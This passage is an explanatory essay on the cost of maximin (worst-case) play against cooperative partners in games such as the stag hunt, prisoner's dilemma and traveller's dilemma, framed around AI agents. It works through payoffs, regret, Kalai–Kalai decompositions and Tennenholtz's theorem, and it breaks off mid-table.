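# The cost of worst-case play by AI agents facing cooperative partners

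## What is worst-case play, and when is it the right way to play?

Worst-case play is a rule for choosing an action when the result depends partly on what someone else does. The player works out the worst result each action could have and takes the action whose worst result is least bad. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy because it maximises the minimum result. The rule comes from the mathematics of games such as two-handed poker, where one side wins whatever the other loses, and a proof supports its use in those games. In most dealings between people, firms or computer programs, however, both sides can gain, and the rule can lead a player to turn down a partner who would have cooperated.

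Suppose two AI agents, working for different companies, can each either commit to a large joint job or take small jobs alone. They cannot talk beforehand. If both commit, each earns 4. If only one commits, it earns 1 and the other earns 3. If both take small jobs, each earns 2. One agent thinks the other might not commit, so it takes small jobs, which guarantees it at least 2. But the other agent had committed, so it earns 1 and the cautious agent earns 3, when each could have earned 4.

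Language models have already faced this kind of choice in experiments. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams on one shared reward, then tested successive versions of it on an eight-player game. The joint option paid off only if six agents joined, while the solo option paid a guaranteed 4 tokens a round. The share of agents choosing the joint option fell steadily after training step 100. In their written reasoning, the agents mostly discussed uncertainty and said little about getting ahead of the others. After a first round in which only four agents joined, one leaned towards staying solo because that was "the safe play". Its caution rested partly on a forecast, since four joiners in one round is some evidence against six in the next. Worst-case play in the strict sense uses no forecast and considers only what could happen.

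### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of actions. Here is the one for the two agents, with the agent's payoff first and the other side's second.

| | Other takes the joint task | Other works solo |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes the joint task** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent works solo** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces it to a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if every man keeps his post, and one of them runs off after a passing hare. In Skyrms's basic version, a hare is worth the same whatever the others do. The table above follows a variant he also allows, in which the hare hunter does a little better if the other hunts the stag, because nobody competes for the hare.

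A player can choose an action at random, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each action, and compare strategies by their expected payoffs. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A best reply to the other side's strategy is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against it. In the stag hunt, the best reply to the joint task is the joint task, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the best reply to solo work is solo work, which earns 2 instead of 1.

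A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing alone. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. The stag hunt has two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both sides play joint and one where both play solo, and a third in which each side tosses a fair coin to choose.

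So the right action depends on what the agent expects. Suppose it thinks the other player will take the joint task with probability q. Joining earns 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and working solo earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so joining is better exactly when q is above one half. In Skyrms's version, a shared stag is worth 4, hunting the stag alone is worth 0, and a hare is worth 3. Hunting the stag is then better only if the other player will do the same with probability above three quarters, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either should hunt the hare.

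### Four games

The stag hunt and three other small games cover most of the ways caution and cooperation can lead to different choices. In the table, A and B are each side's two possible actions.

| Game | Both A | Own A, other B | Own B, other A | Both B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (A: joint task, B: solo) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (A: cooperate, B: defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
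| Battle of the sexes | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Two conventions | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to testify, or "defect". Both would be better off if both kept silent. In the battle of the sexes, the two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, like two programs that must agree on a file format when each is already built around its own. In the game of two conventions, both players want to match and agree that A is better, but a pair already using B stays there because a player who switches alone gets nothing.

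The first three are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so both can gain by cooperating. In the game of two conventions, their interests agree completely, and the only obstacle is that neither knows what the other will do.

### The maximin strategy and the security level

Write u(x, y) for the agent's expected payoff when it plays the strategy x and the other side plays y. The security level, v, is

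v = max_x min_y u(x, y)

For a given x, the inner minimum is the agent's payoff when the other side plays the y that is worst for the agent. The outer maximum is the largest value of that payoff over all x. An x that achieves it is a maximin strategy, and v is the payoff it guarantees. Only the other side's pure actions need checking, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against those actions, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

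In the stag hunt, the joint task pays 4 or 1, so its worst case is 1. Solo work pays 3 or 2, so its worst case is 2. If the agent takes the joint task with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p when its partner joins and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p when its partner works solo. The worst case is therefore 2 − p, which is below 2 whenever p is above 0. The security level is 2, and the agent can guarantee it only by always working solo.

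The guarantee is a minimum, and the agent may well get more. A solo worker who meets a joiner, for example, gets 3. A strategy's realised payoff is what it earns against the partner it actually meets. Most disputes over the value of caution are about the difference between that payoff and another the agent could have had.

Mixing does sometimes raise the guarantee. The lecture chapter *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* contains a useful example in which the other side's payoffs are simply blank:

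| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **B** | 6 | 2 | 1 |

These are the agent's payoffs. T guarantees 3 and B guarantees 1, so T is the safer pure action. But an agent that plays T 80% of the time and B 20% of the time earns, on average, 3.6 against L, 3.6 against M and 4.2 against R. This mixture guarantees an average of 3.6, and no other mixture guarantees more.

An agent can work out its worst-case strategy without knowing the other side's payoffs, which is useful when dealing with strangers. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, add that the calculation is easy. It is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even at large scale. The programme finds the mixture of actions that maximises v, where the mixture must earn at least v against each of the other side's actions. By contrast, they note that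 no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding Nash equilibria in mixed strategies, even with two players.

The rule ignores the other side's payoffs, which is why half of the table is blank. An agent following it therefore cannot tell a partner who would profit from joining the deal from an enemy who would profit from wrecking it.

### Why it is right when one side's gain is the other's loss

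In a two-player zero-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to zero. The example above becomes zero-sum if each blank contains the negative of the agent's payoff.

If the agent must announce its mixture first and the opponent then replies as harmfully as it can, the most the agent can secure is max_x min_y u(x, y), its security level. If the opponent must announce first, the lowest payoff it can hold the agent to is min_y max_x u(x, y). This is at least as large as the security level, because going second cannot hurt the agent. In the example, the agent secures 3 going first and 4 going second if both sides are limited to pure actions. Mixing removes this difference. If the opponent plays L with probability 2/5 and M with probability 3/5, the agent gets 3.6 from either T or B, which is also what it can guarantee by going first.

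John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens. The minimax theorem holds that for any finite payoff table, with mixed strategies allowed,

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

and the common number is the value of the game. In a zero-sum game an agent therefore loses nothing by being predictable in its probabilities. The opponent may know the mixture and still cannot push the agent below the value, and an opponent who plays well never lets the agent above it.

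The theorem connects worst-case play to equilibrium. The lecture chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* contains the argument for a slightly wider class of games, in which any outcome better for one player is worse for the other. Let x* be the agent's strategy and y* the opponent's strategy in any equilibrium.

- Since y* is a best reply to x*, no other move gives the opponent more.
- Whatever is best for the opponent is worst for the agent, so no other move gives the agent less. The equilibrium payoff is therefore the worst case of x*.
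- No strategy has a worst case above the security level, so the equilibrium pays the agent at most v.
- It also pays at least v, because x* does as well against y* as any maximin strategy would, and a maximin strategy never earns less than v.

The equilibrium payoff is then v, and x* is a maximin strategy. Conversely, in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, any pair of maximin strategies, one for each player, forms an equilibrium. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and if the players play their parts of different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. An agent can therefore find its strategy without guessing which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

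Even here, playing safe is optimal only against an opponent who makes no mistakes. If the opponent in the example always played L, the agent could earn 6 with B but only 3.6 with its maximin mixture. But the opponent has no reason to always play L, and one who noticed the agent switching to B would respond with R, leaving the agent with 1.

### The step that fails once both can gain

That argument depends on the inference that whatever is best for the opponent is worst for the agent. This inference can fail when joint gains are possible. Suppose the agent takes the joint task in the stag hunt. The other side does best by joining too, which gives each of them 4. Working solo would hurt the agent most, leaving it with 1, but the other side would then get 3 instead of 4.

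The same check across all four games:

| Game | Agent plays | Other's best reply, and what the agent gets | Most harmful move, and what the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Joint task | Joint task: 4 | Solo: 1 |
| Stag hunt | Solo | Solo: 2 | Solo: 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect: 0 | Defect: 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect: 1 | Defect: 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | A | A: 2 | B: 0 |
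| Battle of the sexes | B | B: 1 | A: 0 |
| Two conventions | A | A: 4 | B: 0 |
| Two conventions | B | B: 2 | A: 0 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner defects just as a malicious one would, so worst-case play and equilibrium play both lead to defection. Worst-case play is a mistake there only if the partner is willing to cooperate against its own immediate interest. In the other three games, a selfish partner who expects the agent to join or match does best by doing the same.

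Even so, the cautious agent in the stag hunt is not being foolish. The other side might work solo without any malice, because it is just as nervous or has misread the situation. If both sides play safe, each is making a best reply to the other. Both get 2, and nothing in their experience shows them that 4 was available.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, interpret a maximin player as either a pessimist who always assumes the worst or a strategist who expects the opponent to respond in the opponent's own best interest. In a zero-sum game the two play the same way, so a cautious rule can also be a clever one. In a stag hunt, the strategist would choose the joint task, expecting the partner to join in, while the pessimist would work alone.

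Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that worst-case play uses only the agent's own payoffs, so in any game it always amounts to solving a zero-sum game against an imagined adversary whose payoffs are the negatives of the agent's. Von Neumann's theorem applies to that imagined game, and the security level is its value. But the real partner may have different payoffs from the imagined adversary.

In every game, an equilibrium still gives each player at least its security level, because a player who was getting less would switch to a maximin strategy. But it can now give more, as in the stag hunt, where the security level is 2 and each player gets 4 in the better equilibrium. Maximin strategies also no longer need to be best replies to each other. Another lecture chapter, also called *Non-Cooperative Games*, works through an example of the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each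 other. Yielding is the only maximin strategy, with a security level of 1, but the best reply to a driver who yields is to go straight.

Equilibrium play also loses some of its advantages outside zero-sum games. Nash pointed out in 1950 that equilibria in these games can give different payoffs, and that players can no longer freely combine strategies from different equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, if each player plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, they fail to coordinate and both get 0, which is less than either could have guaranteed itself by randomising.

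## What is given up when the other side would have cooperated, and who loses it?

When an agent works solo in the stag hunt and the other side joins, the agent gets 3, which is 1 more than its security level of 2 and 1 less than the 4 it would have earned by joining. The other side gets 1 instead of 4. People who disagree about how much is lost through caution are often counting different gains and losses from this example.

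The security level is the least useful of these benchmarks for judging how a game went, because it describes a worst case that may not have happened. For this reason, Hargreaves Heap and Seven object to a standard argument for equilibrium play, that it gives every player at least its security level. The argument compares what equilibrium players receive with the minimum a maximin player is guaranteed, not with what the maximin player actually receives.

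### Regret, the best equilibrium and the best joint outcome

The narrowest comparison is with the best reply to what the partner actually did. The difference is the agent's regret:

regret(x, y) = max_x' u(x', y) − u(x, y)

Here x is the agent's strategy, y is the partner's, and x' ranges over the strategies the agent could have used instead. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) traces the idea to the decision theorists Niehans and Savage, who arrived at it separately around 1950. An agent that works alone when its partner joins has a regret of 1, because it earns 3 and could have earned 4. An agent that joins when its partner works alone also has a regret of 1, because it earns 1 and could have earned 2.

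Regret is calculated with the partner's move held fixed, so it completely misses the loss when both sides work solo. Each is making a best reply, so both have zero regret, even though the better equilibrium would have paid each of them 4. The loss appears only when the result is compared with that equilibrium or with the best joint outcome, which pays the pair 8.

In the stag hunt, the better equilibrium is also the best joint outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. A cautious agent that defects in a single round against a cooperating partner loses nothing by three measures. Its regret is zero because defecting is the best reply, and its payoff of 4 is 3 more than it would get at the equilibrium and 1 more than it would get from mutual cooperation.

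### The partner's share of the loss

In that prisoner's dilemma, the partner gets 0 instead of 3, and the pair earns 4 instead of 6. The agent gains 1, the partner loses 3 and the pair loses 2. In the stag hunt, the agent loses 1, the partner loses 3 and the pair loses 4.

So the agent's own loss can be a small part of the joint loss, and the agent can even gain while the pair loses. If the two agents work for different companies, a company that checks only its own agent's earnings would put the cost of caution in the stag hunt at 1, a quarter of the joint loss, and would see a gain from caution in the prisoner's dilemma.

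Worst-case play can save one player little and cost the other a lot. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, describe a game in which only one player has a choice. If it acts, it loses $1 and the other player gains $101. If it does nothing, both get $0. Doing nothing is both the worst-case choice and the selfish one. It saves the player $1 and costs the other $101. Kalai and Kalai write that this outcome makes sense for prisoners in separate cells. If the two players could talk and sign an agreement, the natural deal would be for the first to act and the second to pay it $51, leaving each with $50.

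### Shared and opposed parts of a game

Why the loss falls so unevenly becomes clearer with a device from Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. They split any two-player game into a part where the players' interests are identical and a part where they are exactly opposed. If an outcome pays the agent a and the other side b, then

- the shared part pays each of them (a + b)/2, and
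- the opposed part pays the agent (a − b)/2 and the other side the negative of that.

The two parts add up to the original payoffs. The opposed part is a zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies to it. The shared part is a team game, where the only sensible aim is the highest shared payoff. Here is the split for the stag hunt.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part (each) | Opposed part (agent, other) |
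|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 4, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 |
| Agent joins, other works solo | 1, 3 | 2 | −1, +1 |
| Agent works solo, other joins | 3, 1 | 2 | +1, −1 |
| Both work solo | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |

The shared part gives each side 4 if both join and 2 otherwise. If either side works solo, each therefore loses the surplus of 2, a total of 4 for the pair. When the agent works solo and the partner joins, the opposed part also moves 1 from the partner to the agent, so the agent ends up 1 worse off and the partner 3 worse off than if both had joined.

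The same calculation applies to any two-player game. The agent's loss is half the joint loss minus what the opposed part shifts to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator lowers the joint payoff by 2. The agent's half of that loss is 1, but the opposed part shifts 2 to it, so it gains 1. In the game of two conventions, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, so the opposed part is always zero and they split any loss evenly.

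Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, also use the split between the shared and opposed parts of a game to propose a fair division. Each player gets the best result in the shared part, plus or minus the value of the opposed part. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One makes $3 a customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they pick the same place. The beach is better for each vendor whatever the other does, so it is also each one's worst-case choice. With both there, they earn $300 and $100. If the $1 vendor went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total.

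The $1 vendor would be $20 worse off at the airport, and so would refuse to go without compensation. In the proposed division, the $3 vendor pays the other $160, which leaves them with $440 and $240 respectively. Kalai and Kalai say that this requires binding agreements and side payments. Without those, the vendors still earn $280 less than they could, but it would be odd to blame either vendor's caution for the gap. The best joint outcome shows how much surplus there is, but how much of it was lost to caution depends on what the partner would have done.

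### Three kinds of cooperative partner

An unconditional cooperator does its part to reach the better outcome whatever the agent does. The calculations above assume this kind of partner, and it is the kind with which the loss is split most unevenly. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, this partner loses 3 when the agent plays safe.

A reciprocator cooperates only if the agent does. In a single round, it needs some way to tell what the agent will do, such as a public commitment that it sees before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both get 3 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects, because the reciprocator then defects too. Playing safe by defecting therefore gives the agent 2 less than cooperating, whereas against an unconditional cooperator it gives 1 more. Over repeated rounds, a reciprocator can respond to the agent's previous move, which changes the comparison again.

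The agent's regret depends on whether it is measured against the reciprocator's move or the reciprocator's rule. The reciprocator defected, and defecting was the best reply to that move, so the regret is zero. But the best reply to the reciprocator's rule was to cooperate, which makes the regret 2. An agent that reviews its games move by move would conclude that it had made no mistakes, because every reciprocator it met defected.

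A convention-seeking partner wants to match the agent and will go along with whichever convention the two settle on. In the game of two conventions, either pure action could earn 0, so the maximin strategy is a mixture. If the agent plays A with probability p, it earns on average 4p against a partner on A and 2(1 − p) against a partner on B. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 4/3. The agent thus plays B, the worse convention, twice as often as A, because matches on B pay half as much.

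Both sides earn 4/3 on average, instead of 4 against a partner already using A or 2 against a partner using B. The agent gets exactly its guarantee in either case, whereas a solo worker in the stag hunt earns more when the other side joins. The mixture also undermines the partner's attempt to coordinate, because a partner who knew the agent's exact probabilities would earn 4/3 from either A or B and have no reason to settle on one.

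The table shows each side's loss from the agent's worst-case play, with gains as negative numbers. Losses are measured against mutual cooperation in the first four rows and against a match on the partner's convention in the last two.

| Game and partner | Agent loses | Partner loses | Pair loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, partner joins regardless | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Stag hunt, partner joins only if the agent does | 2 | 2 | 4 |
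| Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates regardless | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, partner cooperates only if the agent does | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two conventions, partner uses A | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Two conventions, partner uses B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

### A large private loss: the traveller's dilemma

In the traveller's dilemma, the agent itself can give up nearly everything on offer. The economist Kaushik Basu devised the game in 1994 and describes it in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical antiques and does not know what they were worth. It asks each traveller, separately, to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, it pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, it pays the traveller who wrote the lower number that amount plus $2, and pays the other the lower number minus $2.

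If the other traveller claims 2, a claim of 2 earns $2 and every other claim earns nothing. So the security level is $2, and the only way to guarantee it is to claim 2 every time. If the other traveller claims 100, a claim of 2 earns $4, but a claim of 99 would have earned $101, so the regret is $97. The other traveller gets nothing, whereas two claims of 100 would have earned them $100 each. Ismail (2014) points out in *Maximin equilibrium* that the lowest claim is the worst reply to almost any other. Against any claim of 7 or more, it earns less than every alternative.

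The measured loss depends heavily on the benchmark, because the equilibrium pays no more than cautious play. If both travellers plan to claim 100, either does better by claiming 99. If both plan to claim 99, either does better by claiming 98, and so on down to 2. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2 and get $2 each. An agent that claims 2 against a partner who claims 100 gets $4, which is $2 more than in equilibrium, $96 less than if both had claimed 100, and $97 less than if it had made its best reply, 99.

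### What people claim

Few people claim 2. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005), 51 members of the Game Theory Society each submitted a strategy, which played against everyone else's. One entrant, drawn at random, received 20 times their average payoff, which came to $1,700. Of the 45 who chose a single number, 3 chose 2, 10 chose 100 and 23 chose something from 95 to 99. The claim of 97 earned the highest average, $85.09, and the claim of 2 earned the lowest, $3.92.

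The entrants knew the argument for claiming 2 as well as anyone does. *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (Moro, Auday and Tohmé, 2018) mentions that their invitation included Basu's 1994 paper, so they also knew the argument against it. That may have made it easier for each of them to expect high claims from the others. The result is still a good measure of what caution costs in a population like this one. Against mostly cooperative strangers, making the safe claim meant giving up more than $80 out of $85 for a guarantee of $2.

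How close people come to worst-case play can depend on the penalty for a wrong guess. In *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, Holt describes an experiment that he and colleagues, including Capra, published in 1999. Students chose claims between 80 and 200 cents for ten rounds, with a new random partner each round. The bonus and penalty ranged from 5 to 80 cents. In every version the only equilibrium is for both to claim 80, which is also the worst-case claim. With a 5-cent or 10-cent penalty, claims started at about 180 cents and rose slightly. With an 80-cent penalty, they started at around 120 and fell towards 80 in the last four rounds.

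Against a partner who claims 180 cents, the best reply is 179. With a 5-cent bonus, that reply earns 184 cents, while the safe claim of 80 earns 85. With an 80-cent bonus, the reply earns 259 cents and the safe claim earns 160. The regret from playing safe is 99 cents in both versions, because both payoffs include the bonus. But the larger bonus makes claiming 179 riskier. If the partner claims 80, a claim of 179 earns 75 cents in the first version, 5 below the guarantee, and nothing in the second. The students mostly passed up the safe claim when it protected 5 cents, and came to choose it when it protected 80.

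Games played only once follow the same pattern. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013) cites results from a game in which players could claim from 180 to 300. About 80% of people claimed 290 or more when the bonus and penalty were small, while about 80% claimed the minimum when they were large.

Minimax regret, another cautious rule, fits this pattern better than maximin does. It picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Halpern and Pass calculate that in the original game, any claim from 96 to 100 has a largest regret of 3, whereas a claim of 2 can leave a regret of 97. If both players restrict themselves to 96 to 100 and apply the rule again, it selects 97, the claim that did best among the game theorists. Once the penalty reaches 50, the rule selects 2. Two rules that guard against the worst case can therefore lead to almost opposite choices,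 depending on whether the worst case is a low payoff or a large missed gain. Moro and colleagues caution that a player who expects the other to claim 97 should claim 96, which restarts the undercutting. Halpern and Pass avoid this by assuming that players have very little confidence in one another's reasoning.

Caution is not the only reason for low claims, however. A bigger bonus also makes undercutting more tempting, so a player who drops to 80 may be chasing the reward. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, researchers varied each player's own bonus and penalty separately from the partner's. The change in a player's own terms accounted for the whole fall in claims, so concern about the partner's losses does not explain it. The remaining explanations are fear of the penalty and desire for the bonus. Moro and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment that raised only the penalty or only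 the bonus, and either change lowered claims.

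## When does worst-case play cost nothing, or even pay?

In the traveller's dilemma, the safe claim of 2 gave up more than $80 against the claims that game theorists made. It gives up nothing against a player who follows the equilibrium, because the equilibrium claim is also 2 and pays the same $2 that the safe claim guarantees. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, call a game unprofitable if no player's equilibrium payoff exceeds its security level. The maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same in the traveller's dilemma, but they differ in other unprofitable games, where maximin looks like the better choice because it offers the same payoff without the risk.

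### An equilibrium that pays no more than the guarantee

The economist John Harsanyi discussed this game in 1964, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through it. The agent chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

From any pair of actions, one side can gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. In it, the agent plays Top with probability 4/5, so the other side earns 8/5 from either column. The other side plays Left with probability 1/2, so the agent earns 3/2 from either row.

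If the agent plays Top with probability only 1/4, it earns 3/2 whether the other side plays Left or Right, so it guarantees its equilibrium payoff. The agent's equilibrium strategy guarantees much less, since it earns 0.4 if the other side plays Right. The other side can also guarantee its equilibrium payoff, 8/5, by playing Left with probability 2/5.

The two mixtures differ because an equilibrium mixture makes the other side indifferent between its actions, while the maximin mixture here makes the agent indifferent to what the other side does. The agent therefore needs the other side's payoffs to calculate the equilibrium mixture, but only its own to calculate the maximin mixture. If it misjudges its partner's payoffs, it will get the equilibrium mixture wrong, but its maximin mixture will still be correct.

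Harsanyi concluded that rational players should use their maximin strategies in such games. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), though the maximin strategies seemed preferable to them. Aumann went further in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985), writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

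This advice stops being good once everyone expects people to follow it. If the other side knows that the agent will play Top a quarter of the time, it can always play Left and earn 3.25 instead of 1.6. The agent still gets 3/2, but if it sees this coming, it will want to play Top and earn 3. The other side will then want to play Right. Each side has a reason to leave its safe strategy, and gives up its guarantee by leaving. Only the equilibrium avoids this problem, and its payoffs are no higher.

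Both rules also do badly compared with what the pair could have had. If the other side always played Left and the agent tossed a coin between Top and Bottom, they would average 2 and 2.5. They would need an agreement to do this, because the agent would be tempted to play Top every time and earn 3. Still, the equality in Harsanyi's game reflects a poor equilibrium as much as a good guarantee.

The equality is also easy to upset. Ismail starts from a game of the same type, in which the guarantees and the equilibrium payoffs are both 3 and 4, and gives each player one more action, called "trick". With the small penalty set at 0.01, the game becomes:

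| | a | b | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −0.01, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −0.01, 0 |
| **Trick** | 0, −0.01 | 0, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

Any strategy that uses a or b can now lose a little if the other side plays Trick, so the maximin strategy is to play Trick and be sure of 0. Two cautious players therefore both get 0. The old equilibrium, which gives the players 3 and 4, remains, because a player who switched from it to Trick would get 0. So each cautious player gives up 3 or 4 to avoid losing 0.01 to a move that its partner has no reason to make, unless the partner is expecting Trick too. In practice the other side can nearly always do some small harm with little loss to itself, and a payoff table that omits such moves will understate how much players lose by being cautious.

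### What people do in unprofitable games

Experiments support the doubts about equilibrium play in unprofitable games, but not the idea that people will play safe instead. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two of these games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium play nor safe play accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and this difference in risk affected which of the two predicted choices better. Players did not converge on either strategy with experience.

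*Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* studied a game in which each player had two actions and directly entered the probability of playing each one. Players' choices were still far from both the equilibrium and the maximin mixtures. Quantal response equilibrium predicted the averages well. This model assumes that people choose better actions more often but make mistakes, and that everyone allows for everyone else's mistakes.

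Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer offer a possible reason why experience does so little to settle how players act. They studied a class of unprofitable games with three actions per player, in which players gradually move towards actions that have done well. Neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy was a stable resting point. Depending on the game, play could settle on a mixed equilibrium, move away from it or circle around it.

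### Tennenholtz's theorem

Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, proved that the match between guarantee and equilibrium in Harsanyi's game holds across a large family of games with two players and two actions each. In these games, no action dominates another by being never worse and sometimes better. The games are also generic, meaning that a player who switches actions while the other player's action stays fixed always gets a different payoff. If the agent's maximin strategy in such a game randomizes between its two actions, its security level equals its payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

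The agent's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Tennenholtz solves for both strategies and compares the results, but there is a shorter method.

1. Since neither row dominates and there are no ties, the agent's better row depends on what the other side does. Some probability of Left, strictly between 0 and 1, therefore makes the two rows equally good for the agent. For the same reason, some probability of Top makes the two columns equally good for the other side. When both use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. Call the agent's payoff in it E.
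2. Against the other side's equilibrium mixture, both rows pay the agent E. So every strategy the agent has earns E against that mixture, including its maximin strategy.
3. As the agent raises its probability of Top, its payoff against Left moves along one straight line and its payoff against Right along another. Neither line is flat, because there are no ties. The guarantee is the lower of the two. It can only peak strictly between 0 and 1 where the lines cross, since anywhere else the agent could raise the lower one by shifting a little. So the maximin mixture earns the same amount, v, against Left and against Right.
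4. It therefore earns v against any mixture of Left and Right, including the equilibrium one. By step 2 it also earns E there, so v = E.

The maximin value and the mixed-equilibrium payoff both equal (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). In Harsanyi's game that is (6 − 0)/(3 − 0 − 1 + 2) = 3/2. The formula does not include the other side's payoffs, so in these games an agent could calculate its mixed-equilibrium payoff without knowing anything about its partner's interests.

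Under the theorem, the guarantee equals the expected payoff of an equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but the game may have better equilibria. Tennenholtz's example is two people who each send a message over one of two lines. Suppose the fast line is worth 90 to someone who has it alone, the slow line is worth 72, and sharing a line halves its value. In the mixed equilibrium, each sender picks the fast line two thirds of the time and averages 60. The maximin strategy picks it four ninths of the time and guarantees an average of 60. If they took different lines, they would earn 90 and 72. Tennenholtz notes that a mediator who directed them over repeated rounds could get them more than the guarantee.

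The condition that the maximin strategy must be a mixture matters too. In Tennenholtz's counterexample it is pure:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

The agent's lowest possible payoff is 40 from Top and 50 from Bottom. Any probability on Top lowers its payoff against Right, so its best guarantee is 50, from always playing Bottom. In the only equilibrium, the agent plays Top and Bottom with equal probability and the other side plays Left 20% of the time. The agent's expected payoff is then 52, which is 2 more than its guarantee.

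However, a cautious agent doesn't necessarily lose those 2. If its partner plays the equilibrium mixture, Bottom earns 60 a fifth of the time and 50 the rest, which averages 52. If the partner knew the agent would play Bottom, it would choose Left, to get 200 instead of 90, and the agent would earn 60. The agent can be sure of just 50, but it averages less than 52 only if the partner plays Right more often than in equilibrium.

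### Larger games

With many players, the guaranteed payoff usually falls below the equilibrium payoff. To bound the shortfall, Tennenholtz calls a strategy C-competitive if, as the number of players grows, it guarantees at least 1/C of the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff.

Now many senders share the two lines, and each line's value is split equally among its users. The slow line is worth a fraction α of the fast one. Tennenholtz's safe strategy picks the fast line with probability α/(1 + α), so it uses the slow line more often. Its payoff is lowest when the other senders split evenly between the lines. In a large crowd, the equilibrium payoff is then (1 + α)²/(4α) times the payoff the strategy guarantees. This ratio is 1 if the lines are equally fast. It is 9/8 if the slow line is half as fast, so the agent can be sure of about 89% of its equilibrium payoff. When α is below one third, always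 using the fast line guarantees more. By using whichever strategy guarantees more, the agent keeps the ratio at or below 4/3 for any speeds.

The ratio is worse in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder knows its own valuation and that the others' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With two bidders, the equilibrium is to bid half of one's valuation. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80% of the time and expects to gain 0.32. In the worst case, the rival bids its full valuation, so a bid of 0.4 wins 40% of the time and the expected gain falls to 0.16. As the number of bidders grows, the ratio rises from 2 towards e, or about 2.72.

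But the safe bid and the equilibrium bid are the same. Against a rival who bids its full valuation, a bid of b wins with probability b and gains 0.8 − b, and the product is largest at 0.4. The two bids also match when there are more bidders. So a cautious bidder facing equilibrium bidders loses nothing, even though its guarantee is less than half of what it expects to earn. A ratio like 9/8 or e measures how much worse the agent could do if others behaved badly, not how much it gives up by being careful.

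Pruzhansky (2011), in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions, in games with any number of players, for maximin strategies to earn the same expected payoff as equilibria in which every player mixes over all its actions.

### When two cautious players beat every equilibrium

So far, worst-case play has at best matched equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that it can do better when both sides use it. This is their example with a third action for one player:

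| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
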